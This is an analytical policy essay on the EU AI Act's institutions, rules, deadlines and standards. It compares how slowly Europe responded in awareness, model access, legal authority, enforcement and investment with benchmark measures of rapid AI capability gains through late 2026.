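# Why European AI policy has been slow to respond to rapid capability gains: institutional, political and competitive explanations

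## Who makes AI policy in Europe and what the AI Act covers

In 2024 the European Union (EU), a bloc of 27 countries, adopted the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the world's first comprehensive law on artificial intelligence. The legal scholar Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that regulators elsewhere had mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, while the EU chose rules that companies must obey. Yet the leaders of the 27 countries held their first in-depth discussion of AI only on 13 November 2026, in Dublin, after two years of very fast progress in AI models. Understanding why the law came so long before this discussion requires knowing who in Europe can decide what, and what the AI Act covers.

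### Who can do what

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts EU laws and, with few exceptions, is the only body that can propose them. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, must then agree on the same text. Their negotiators usually settle it in closed talks with the Commission, called "trilogues", before Parliament and the Council vote on the result. According to European Sources Online, a reference service on EU affairs, the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the Council fixed its position in December 2022 and Parliament in June 2023, and the negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023. The formal votes followed in March and May 2024.

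The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds governments and private companies directly, and individuals can rely on it in national courts, as Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues explain in *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026). The EU's other main kind of law, the directive, takes effect through laws that each country passes.

The European Council, which is separate from the Council, brings together the heads of state or government of the 27 EU countries, its own president and the president of the Commission. The EU treaties task it with setting the Union's political direction and bar it from passing laws. The leaders can therefore press the Commission for a proposal on AI or promise action at home, but they cannot amend the AI Act themselves.

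National governments keep considerable power over AI policy. The AI Act leaves their powers over national security untouched, and it does not apply to AI systems that serve only military, defence or national security purposes (Article 2; see *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a copy of the Act with the latest changes marked by the law firm Osborne Clarke). They also control most public money, as the EU's own budget is roughly 1% of its members' combined income. A member state that wants its own institute for testing AI models, or wants its intelligence services to study one, can act without an EU law. Under the Act, each member state must also name the authorities that will enforce it, adopt rules on penalties, and set up at least one "regulatory sandbox", a scheme in which companies can try out new AI systems under official supervision.

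The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Act defines it as a function of the Commission, not an independent agency, and references to the "AI Office" in the text mean the Commission. The office also supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise other AI systems, except those used by EU bodies, which are covered by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for EU institutions. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes this division of labour, as well as a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts who advise the enforcers. The AI Office is still hiring, Politis reported in *EU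 Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is a separate body based in Athens. It advises governments and EU institutions, helps them prepare for large cyberattacks, and drafts certification schemes for secure products. It cannot pass laws, and it does not supervise AI models under the AI Act. Its field still overlaps with that of the AI Office, which has to monitor risks including the use of AI in cyberattacks.

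### Rules for AI systems, by use

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose models. AI systems are more or less finished tools, and the Act's requirements for them depend on what people use them for. General-purpose models are ones that developers can build into many tools. For example, a program that ranks job applicants is a system, while the language model inside it, which could also draft letters or write code, is a general-purpose model, often made by a different company.

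Most duties in both halves fall on the "provider", the company that develops the product or has it developed and sells it under its own name. Organisations that use an AI system in their work, which the Act calls "deployers", also have some duties. A provider based outside the EU, for example in California or Beijing, has to comply if it offers its product in the EU or if people use its system's output there. The Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, except for trials in real-world conditions, and places no duties on people who use AI privately.

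The half on systems has four levels. At the top are outright bans. The European Commission, in its overview *AI Act*, lists nine prohibited practices, among them:

- manipulating people in harmful ways, or exploiting their vulnerabilities
- "social scoring", which means rating people by their behaviour or character and then treating them badly on that basis
- building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or from security cameras
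- inferring emotions at work or in schools
- generating sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

Several of the bans have exceptions. Police generally may not use live facial recognition in public places, but they may use it to search for a missing person, prevent a terrorist attack or find a suspect in a serious crime. They need prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they may start without it, but must request it within 24 hours.

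The second level, high-risk systems, takes up most of the Act. A system can be high-risk because it serves a sensitive purpose listed in an annex, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a surgical robot. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. They must also show, in a "conformity assessment", that the system meets these requirements. Harmonised standards, which are technical specifications from the European standards bodies, are supposed to spell out the Act's general requirements so that each company doesn't have to interpret them alone. A provider that follows these standards is legally presumed to comply.

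The next tier down covers systems with transparency duties only. Chatbot users have to be told that they are dealing with a machine. Providers of tools that generate images, sound, video or text have to put machine-readable marks in the output, and whoever publishes a deepfake has to label it. The European Commission, in *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026), says the labelling duty also covers AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it or taken editorial control.

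All other AI systems are free of such rules, and the Commission considers most AI to fall into this group. But at every risk level, companies that provide or deploy AI systems have to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI.

### Rules for general-purpose models

The second half of the Act's rules applies to general-purpose AI models, regardless of how they are used. The Act defines these as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition is vague about which models qualify, so the Commission has published guidelines. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they point to models that were trained using more than 10^23 floating-point operations and can generate language, images or video.

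A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training a model takes an enormous number of these steps. The Act uses the total number, regardless of how fast the machines work. 10^23 is a one followed by 23 zeros.

All providers of general-purpose models have four duties. They must keep technical documentation, including how they trained and tested the model and how it performed, and give it to the AI Office on request. They must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. They must also publish a summary of the content they used for training. OpenAI says it is now doing this, Axios reported in *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026). Providers that release a model under a free and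 open-source licence, with its weights (the numbers that training produces) publicly available, are exempt from the first two duties.

Providers of models with "systemic risk" have more duties and cannot use the open-source exemption. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that arises from "high-impact capabilities" and can spread widely, with serious effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Commission's examples of systemic risk include help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control over AI.

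Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act uses training computation as a stand-in. Under *Article 51*, as reproduced by the European Commission, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a hundred times the guideline figure for a general-purpose model. Ten thousand chips, each doing a million billion operations a second, would reach it in under two weeks. In an estimate from 2025 or earlier, the Commission put the cost of training a model with that much computation at tens of millions of euros.

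A model above the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue at the same time that its model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission then accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. It can change the threshold itself through a "delegated act", a rule that it adopts under a power in the original law and that Parliament or the Council can block, so a new threshold does not require a new law.

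Once a model is in this class, its provider must

1. evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave
2. assess and reduce systemic risks
3. report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay
4. protect the model, and the machines it runs on, against theft and attack.

The Act does not specify how much testing is enough. Much of that detail is in a voluntary code of practice, which the AI Office helped to bring about and most of the relevant providers have signed. Providers can rely on the code to show that they comply until harmonised standards exist. A provider that has not signed must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

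### Dates, powers and fines

The Act is already law, but its provisions apply in stages. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and reflect the AI Omnibus, a July 2026 amending law that postponed the high-risk rules.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions, and the duty on staff understanding of AI |
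| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models; deadline for member states to name authorities and adopt penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement begins, including the Commission's powers over general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems for non-consensual sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material; end of the grace period for marking the output of generators already on the market |
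| 2 August 2027 | At least one regulatory sandbox should be running in each country |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the listed uses, such as hiring and education |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI inside regulated products |

The duties for general-purpose models took effect a year before the AI Office could enforce them. During that year, the office received information from providers and held talks with them, which the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. These talks are still its first step. Since 2 August 2026, it has also been able to demand information, demand access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to reduce a risk. As a last resort, it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the European market. These powers apply to both OpenAI and Anthropic,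 as Stan pointed out in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

The maximum fine depends on the breach. It is either a fixed sum or a share of the company's worldwide annual turnover, and large companies face the higher of the two. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a summary of the amended law, gives the maximums as €35 million or 7% for prohibited practices, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches of the rules on AI systems, and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading the authorities. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.4 billion for a prohibited practice.

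Only the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* requires a finding that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Refusing to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation, or failing to answer a request for information, is enough for a fine. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its side, and the EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, lower or raise the fine.

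## What counts as a slow response, and how slow Europe has been

The AI Act became law in August 2024, but the Commission could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. Whether Europe looks fast or slow depends partly on which of these dates counts as the response. It also depends on the kind of response, since critics may have in mind a law, data centres, or whether anyone in government understands the newest models. It helps to distinguish five kinds of response, each with its own response lag, the time between a gain in what AI can do and the government action.

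- **Awareness** means that the people who take decisions know what current models can do, from information they can check. The lag ends when ministers or leaders have a reliable account of a new ability. Outsiders can't observe that moment, so they have to go by signs such as a government team that studies models, or a place on the leaders' agenda.
- **Model access** means that a public body can itself test a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given date, before release or soon after. The lag runs from the model's release to the first government test.
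- **Legal authority** means that a binding law lets officials demand something of AI companies. This lag can be negative, if the law comes before the capability.
- **Use of authority** means that officials actually demand documents, inspect a model, order a change or impose a fine. The lag ends with the first such step.
- **Investment** means money for chips, data centres, research and skilled staff, either public or drawn in by public policy. Announcements are cheap, so the lag ends when the new capacity works.

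A government can be ahead on one of these and behind on another. They also depend on each other. For example, an office with the power to demand access to a model learns little from that access without staff who know how to test the model.

Some complaints about European AI policy concern inaction, weak responses or a focus on other problems, rather than speed. Germany, the EU's largest country, had no AI safety or security institute in late 2025, according to *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a joint report by RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations. That is inaction on this one point. InvestAI, an EU programme that aims to mobilise €200 billion for AI, had only about €7 billion in new public money at the time. If the rest of the €200 billion never comes, InvestAI will have been a weak response, however early it was announced. Applying the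 AI Act's high-risk rules a year sooner might have protected job applicants, but officials would have learned very little from it about what a frontier model can do.

Faster procedures would fix slowness but none of these other problems. Some delay is also deliberate. The AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules because a majority of lawmakers wanted them postponed.

### Capability and policy on one calendar

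Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test made up of very hard questions from many academic disciplines, give an idea of how fast AI models have improved. When *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., January 2025) introduced the test, the best model answered 8% of the questions correctly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% in November 2026. The newer model had tools, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

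ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. OpenAI's o3 scored 3%, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., May 2025). Eighteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, a figure from the test's makers that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

A test stops being informative as scores near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Globaia, which charts the index, explains that the method estimates each benchmark's difficulty using the scores of models that took several benchmarks. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. These anchors are arbitrary, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful.

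According to Epoch AI, the research group that runs the index, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models. These models work through a problem step by step before they answer. Models without this feature had been improving by 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI estimate dated the acceleration to April 2024, when the pace rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. By both estimates, the pace roughly doubled while the EU was finishing the AI Act or just after.

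The table lists these figures alongside the main EU dates. Each index score is for the best model released by that date, rounded to a whole point.

| Date | What models could do | What the EU did |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | | Commission proposes the AI Act |
| March 2023 | GPT-4: 126 on the index | |
| December 2023 | | Negotiators agree on the Act |
| August 2024 | Best index score: 130 | Act enters into force |
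| September 2024 | First reasoning models: 137 | |
| Early 2025 | Humanity's Last Exam: 8% | First prohibitions apply (February) |
| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2: 3% | |
| August 2025 | GPT-5: 150 | Duties for general-purpose models apply |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro: 153 | Commission proposes the AI Omnibus |
| July 2026 | Best index score: 162 | AI Omnibus enters into force |
| August 2026 | Best index score: 162 | Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models |
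| November 2026 | Humanity's Last Exam: 74.2%; ARC-AGI-2: 95.8% | EU leaders hold their first in-depth discussion of AI |
| December 2027 | | High-risk rules apply to listed uses (originally August 2026) |

GPT-4 is a reasonable starting point for measuring the lags, because Epoch considers it the first genuinely frontier model in its standard data. Negotiators agreed on the AI Act 9 months after GPT-4's release, and the Act entered into force after 17 months. Its duties for general-purpose models followed after 29 months, and the power to enforce them, including by demanding access to models, after 41. The leaders met in Dublin after 44 months. The investment lag will be at least 45 months, because the EU's planned "gigafactories", which are very large AI data centres, are due in 2027 or 2028.

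Measuring from a later starting point shortens the lags but does not change their order. The Act was already in force when the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. The power to enforce its rules on AI models came 23 months after that release, and the Dublin discussion came 26 months after it.

The Dublin meeting is a rough measure of awareness, since leaders can learn about AI without holding a special session on it. At least one very senior official was publicly alert to fast progress well before the heads of government discussed it in depth together. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said at a budget conference in 2025 that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it in 2026. Negele and colleagues quote the speech as a sign that senior Europeans had begun to take such timelines seriously.

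Europe has also been slow by its own deadlines, a measure that doesn't depend on any view about the future of AI. In the preamble to the AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers acknowledged delays in preparing technical standards for high-risk systems and in setting up national supervision, and said that both had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

### What a year's delay amounts to

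The year between the duties for general-purpose models and the power to enforce them has an exact date at each end, which makes it easy to convert into index points:

1 year × 14 points a year = 14 points

The scores of actual models give much the same answer. On 2 August 2025, when the duties began, the best model on the index was OpenAI's o3-pro, at 147.5. A year later it was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at 162.5, a gain of 15 points. Measured from GPT-5, which came out five days after the duties began and scored 150, the gain is 12.5 points. Each score has a margin of error of a few points, but the ranges for o3-pro and Claude Fable 5 are far from overlapping.

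Fourteen points is also the gap between GPT-4o, OpenAI's main chat model of May 2024, and o1, its reasoning model of that December. Models improved by about that much between the day the companies' duties took effect and the day the Commission could enforce them.

At the older pace of 6 points a year, capabilities would have risen by less than half as many points during the same delay. Parliament and the Council had approved the Act by May 2024, before the first reasoning models appeared. The one-year gap between duties and enforcement turned out to be a larger concession than it was when they approved the Act.

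The sum shows how far the frontier moved during the gap. It doesn't show that companies broke the rules, that earlier powers would have changed how any company behaved, or that the danger grew in proportion to the score. Lawmakers built the gap into the law, so it isn't evidence that the AI Office was slow to act.

Index points are a loose guide to practical ability, too. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the index. The overall score also hides differences between domains. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that the model scored 166 overall, but 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Epoch also recalculates the whole index as it adds models and tests, so old scores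 can shift a little. These limitations would not erase the 14 points, but they are a reason not to treat them as a direct measure of risk.

### The case that Europe was early

Some would argue that Europe has not been slow at all, and on legal authority they have a good case. The Commission proposed what became the first comprehensive AI law 23 months before GPT-4's release, when few politicians anywhere were thinking about the subject. Negele and colleagues, who are critical of Europe on most other counts, describe the AI Office's mandate to gather information from frontier AI companies and regulate them as globally unique. They also note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed the code of practice. Europe did this even though the leading American and Chinese developers are based elsewhere.

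The 2021 draft of the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers added them during the negotiations. For frontier models, it is therefore fairer to date Europe's response to the deal of December 2023. That deal came nine months after GPT-4, which is still quick for a binding law that covers 27 countries.

Defenders of Europe's record can also argue that waiting was sensible. Companies need time to adapt to a new law, and officials who enforce it too early may misread the technology. The case for patience is even stronger for investment, because hundreds of billions of euros spent on data centres could be wasted if the way companies build AI changes. Negele and colleagues themselves raise this risk, and they recommend that the Commission first order a thorough study, to be finished within about six months if possible. Meanwhile, people in Europe have had wide access to the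 leading foreign models and have enjoyed many of the benefits without paying to train them.

This defence works well for legal authority and gives a respectable reason for caution about data centres, but it is much weaker for awareness and model access. A team that studies frontier models costs far less than a data centre. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which does this work for the British government, started with £100 million (about €113 million), under 2% of the new public money in InvestAI. Waiting to build such a team saves little, and a government without one is poorly placed to judge how long it can safely wait on everything else.

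### Europe's position at the end of 2025

Negele and colleagues provide the fullest assessment of Europe's position. Between July and November 2025 they reviewed about 300 English-language sources, including academic papers, government reports and industry analyses, and kept searching until new material added little. Theirs was a narrative review, meaning they weighed the evidence by judgement rather than scoring it by a fixed formula. The research was funded by philanthropy and by income from the two organisations' own operations.

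They asked whether Europe was ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. They think it could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. Being ready for AGI is a harder test than keeping up with existing models, and a reader who thinks AGI is far off could accept most of their facts and worry less.

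Europe's governments have limited awareness of frontier AI, according to the paper. The AI Office started with a budget of €46 million, less than half that of the British institute. The paper considers its team too small to keep the EU institutions informed about the frontier, let alone 27 national governments, and the office has no mandate for defence or national security. France has combined several existing bodies into a national institute for evaluating AI, while Germany's experts are spread across ministries and agencies. The paper describes this weakness as easier to fix than the others, because Europe has the expertise and mainly lacks the political will to bring it into government.

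Their findings on model access mostly concern whether Europeans can use foreign models, not whether governments can test them. They warn that use is not guaranteed. A Biden administration rule, since revoked, limited exports of advanced chips to 18 EU countries and controlled access to the weights of closed models. They credit Britain with wide-ranging access to leading American models for government testing. Their review closed before 2026, when European authorities gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos late.

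Europe does best on legal authority in their account. They have almost nothing to report on how that authority is used, since the Commission's powers over model providers were still months away. Even in early December 2026 those powers were only four months old, too short a record to say much about how firmly the Commission will use them.

The longest list of weaknesses concerns investment and what it buys:

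- The EU has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, against 75% for the United States and 14% for China. These shares are rough, as the underlying data cover only 10–20% of AI supercomputers.
- EU start-ups received around 6% of the money invested in AI start-ups worldwide in the first half of 2024.
- Five planned gigafactories would together hold about 500,000 advanced chips. OpenAI alone expected to have well over a million by the end of 2025.
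- Approval for a new data centre takes about 48 months on average.

The EU has since raised its ambitions. At the Dublin meeting, von der Leyen spoke of seven gigafactories costing about €30 billion, as Xinhua reported in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (November 2026).

Negele and colleagues also estimate that European models trail the best American and Chinese ones by 6 to 12 months. Epoch AI's scores allow a rough check. Mistral, the leading French developer, released Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025 with a score of 135, which OpenAI had reached 8 months earlier. Mistral Medium 3.5 followed in April 2026 with 143, which OpenAI had reached 16 months earlier. Given the margin of error on the later score, the second gap could be about 12 months, and the Medium models may not be the best Mistral can do. Still, the comparison gives no sign that Europe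 was catching up.

Europe's weak position in AI does not by itself show that it responded slowly. It could have acted promptly and still have less computing power than the United States, because American companies have more money and cheaper electricity. The dates of Europe's actions are better evidence, and for investment they also suggest a slow response, since the large data centres that the EU has planned are not due to open until 2027 at the earliest.

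Europe agreed on binding rules for frontier models within nine months of GPT-4's release, but did not gain the power to inspect a model until August 2026. General slowness doesn't account for the early agreement, so an explanation has to show why Europe was early on legal authority but late on awareness, model access, the use of its powers and investment.

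## How long EU lawmaking takes

An obvious place to look for the cause is the EU's way of making laws. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An EU law needs agreement among many actors, including 27 national governments and the political groups in Parliament.
2. They take years to agree.
3. AI models change within months.
4. Therefore, an EU law on AI is out of date by the time it applies.

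This is a European case of the "pacing problem", the claim that technology changes faster than governments can make or revise laws. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Larry Downes's 2009 book *The Laws of Disruption* and pairs it with a difficulty that David Collingridge described in 1982. The harms of a new technology are hard to foresee, and by the time they are clear, the technology is hard to regulate. A legislature that regulates early therefore risks writing the wrong rules.

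The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, applies the same reasoning to AI. It notes that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. It gives the example of rules that use the amount of computation spent on training to decide which models need stricter regulation. Developers can now also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which a training threshold does not measure. The AI Act relies on such a threshold, and OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which use this method, the month after the Act entered into force.

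### Six years from strategy to law

The Commission published its first AI strategy in April 2018 and took until April 2021, three years later, to turn it into a draft law. Before proposing the law, it consulted on a white paper in February 2020 and then assessed the likely impact of its plans (Dods Political Intelligence, *Understanding the EUs risk based approach to regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The European Council also asked the Commission in October 2020 for a clear definition of high-risk AI, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*.

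| Stage | Dates | Months | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the proposal | April 2018 – April 2021 | 36 | The Commission |
| Council's position | April 2021 – December 2022 | 20 | At least four governments, with over 35% of the EU's population |
| Parliament's position | April 2021 – June 2023 | 26 | A majority of Parliament |
| Trilogue | June – December 2023 | 6 | Parliament or the Council |
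| Formal votes and publication | December 2023 – August 2024 | 8 | Parliament or the Council |
| Phasing in | August 2024 – August 2028 | 48 | Nobody, without a new law |

The Council and Parliament worked out their positions at the same time, so the law took 39 months to go from proposal to entry into force.

No single government could veto the law, because the Council needed only a qualified majority, meaning at least 15 of the 27 countries with at least 65% of the EU's population. The governments still acted unanimously, both on their negotiating position in December 2022 and on the final text in February 2024, according to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024).

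The Council spent much of its time redrafting the text. Member states take six-month turns chairing its meetings, so the text passed from Slovenia to France and then to Czechia. In November 2021, seven months after the proposal, Slovenia circulated a partial redraft. "Due to time constraints", it did not yet cover Articles 8 to 22, which held many of the rules for high-risk systems (Council of the EU, 2021).

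Parliament gave the file to two committees jointly. Its political groups agreed on a common position only in April 2023, after months of talks and several postponed votes (Agence Europe, *European Parliament political groups agree on a common position on future legislation*). The trilogue then took five rounds, the last of which was a 36-hour negotiation that *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) calls unprecedented. The rules for general-purpose models were among the most disputed points.

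The Act took another eight months after the deal to enter into force. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024), national ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024, Parliament's committees on 13 February and the full Parliament on 13 March. The full Parliament voted 523 to 46 in favour, with 49 abstentions. Lawyers and linguists checked the text in April, and ministers gave their final approval in May.

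Most EU laws pass faster than the AI Act did. Parliament and the Council can each give a proposal up to three readings, but trilogues usually allow them to agree at the first. They did so for 86% of proposals in the 2019–2024 term, according to *Adoption of OLP acts* (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025). Laws agreed at first reading took 17 months on average, and those that went to a second reading took 39 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2024). The AI Act was agreed at first reading but took 37 months to reach the Council's final vote. Most other first-reading laws went through the same steps, so the procedure alone can't explain the extra 20 months. The difficulty of the subject and disagreement about it are more likely reasons.

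### How general-purpose models entered the text

The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by use, which left no obvious place for a model with many uses. Governments noticed this problem a year before ChatGPT's release. Slovenia's redraft would have kept general-purpose AI out of the law unless someone used it for a high-risk purpose, as Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) documents. In May 2022, France instead proposed that providers carry some duties if their general-purpose systems might serve as high-risk systems, according to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022).

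The Council adopted its position on the AI Act on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The position kept general-purpose AI systems within the law but left the Commission to adapt the duties later, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*.

By January 2023 ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users, and Gstrein and colleagues write that its popularity surprised EU legislators. Parliament's lead negotiators took up general-purpose AI that spring, and some members wanted a separate law for it. Gstrein and colleagues consider Parliament's position of June 2023 the first draft to take full account of the new models. Later that year, the country chairing the Council of the EU argued that rules for models would need more centralised supervision than rules for systems. Council papers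 from these talks assign this supervision to the AI Office. The December deal included both the rules for models and the office.

A faster procedure might have produced a worse AI Act. If the Act had taken the average 17 months, the EU would have finished it in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. The Council's drafts from that year suggest that the law would only have outlined the duties for general-purpose AI. The EU would then have had to amend it almost immediately. Legislators can revise a draft while they negotiate, so slow lawmaking does not always produce an outdated law.

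Some parts of the finished Act were more out of date than others. Its rules on AI in hiring and credit apply however advanced the system is, so better models don't make them obsolete. The training threshold has become more outdated. The list of prohibited practices also had a gap, which lawmakers acknowledged in 2026 when they banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites "technological and societal developments" since the Act's adoption.

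### The wait for standards

Delays continued after the AI Act was adopted because its high-risk rules needed harmonised standards. Since 1985, EU legislators have put only general "essential requirements" into much of their product law and left the technical details to standards. The AI Act, for example, requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, and a standard describes in practical terms what that should contain.

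Two private organisations write these standards, CEN (the European Committee for Standardisation) and CENELEC (its counterpart for electrical technology). They set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. National standards bodies appoint its experts, who come from companies, universities, public authorities and civil society. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, the watchdog for EU institutions, that a few large companies dominate the work. The European Commission replied by citing a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts.

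Commission officials attend the committee's meetings as non-voting observers. Once a standard is finished, the Commission checks it against the law and, if it passes, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard get the legal presumption of compliance only after that publication.

Adam Leon Smith's *What happened* attributes the delay to the complexity of the standards, the limited resources of the organisations, legal requirements that no existing standard covered, and the need for consensus in one of the largest and most diverse committees that European standardisation has had. The timing of the law also made the work harder, because the Commission made its first formal request in 2023, before lawmakers had settled the text, and amended the request in 2025.

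The Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. It also ruled out using an existing international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, to save time, concluding that the standard was based on a different idea of "risk" from the AI Act's.

By October 2025 the delay was serious enough for CEN and CENELEC to make exceptions to their usual procedures. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and allowed a standard to skip its final vote if the public consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gave the last quarter of 2026 as the new target. Even if that target was met, the standards would arrive after 2 August 2026, when the main high-risk rules were due to apply.

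The first standard, on quality management, came out in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as one of the first in a wider set that will also cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging. The standard took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. That was 26 months after the Act entered into force.

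Standards are voluntary, so the high-risk rules could legally have applied without them. Each company would then have had to work out what the general requirements meant in practice. Lawmakers decided this would cost too much and postponed the rules in the AI Omnibus.

The Commission had wanted the rules to start as soon as the standards and guidelines were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. According to Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* (2026), Parliament and the Council made those dates fixed so that the timing would be predictable. If the remaining standards are late again, companies will have to comply without them, which the postponement was supposed to prevent.

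The Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" if standards are late or inadequate. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delay but had no current plans to use this power and might issue guidance instead. Part of the delay therefore came from the Commission's choice to keep waiting for the committee.

### Quicker tools inside the Act

The EU can change some of its AI rules without passing a new law. The Commission can use delegated acts, for example to change the training threshold, but these can amend only "non-essential" parts of a law, and Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object. Guidelines are quicker still because neither institution votes on them. They explain how the Commission interprets the law but don't bind the courts.

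The Commission has relied most on guidelines. In 2025 it published them on prohibited practices, the definition of an AI system and general-purpose models. According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026), the guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft in June 2026, less than two months before the original deadline for the high-risk rules. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models came out in July 2025, a few weeks before the duties it covers began.

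Delegated acts have more legal force, and the Commission has used them more sparingly on frontier models. It has left the systemic-risk threshold at the original Act's 10^25 operations, although reasoning models have made training computation a poorer guide to ability. The AI Omnibus gives the Commission more powers to adopt delegated acts, mostly to fit the AI Act together with product safety laws. Delegated acts are a quick tool, but they can still have distant deadlines. Those on AI in machinery have to apply by August 2028.

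Ojanen and colleagues asked experts in mid-2024 what would keep European AI rules up to date. They used a Policy Delphi, a multi-round survey that aims to bring out disagreements among experts, whereas an ordinary Delphi study aims for consensus. They invited 203 people, of whom 22 answered the first round and 19 the second, 29 different people in all. Most were academics, think-tank and NGO staff, or officials from the Commission and Parliament. Only two people from industry answered the first round and one the second.

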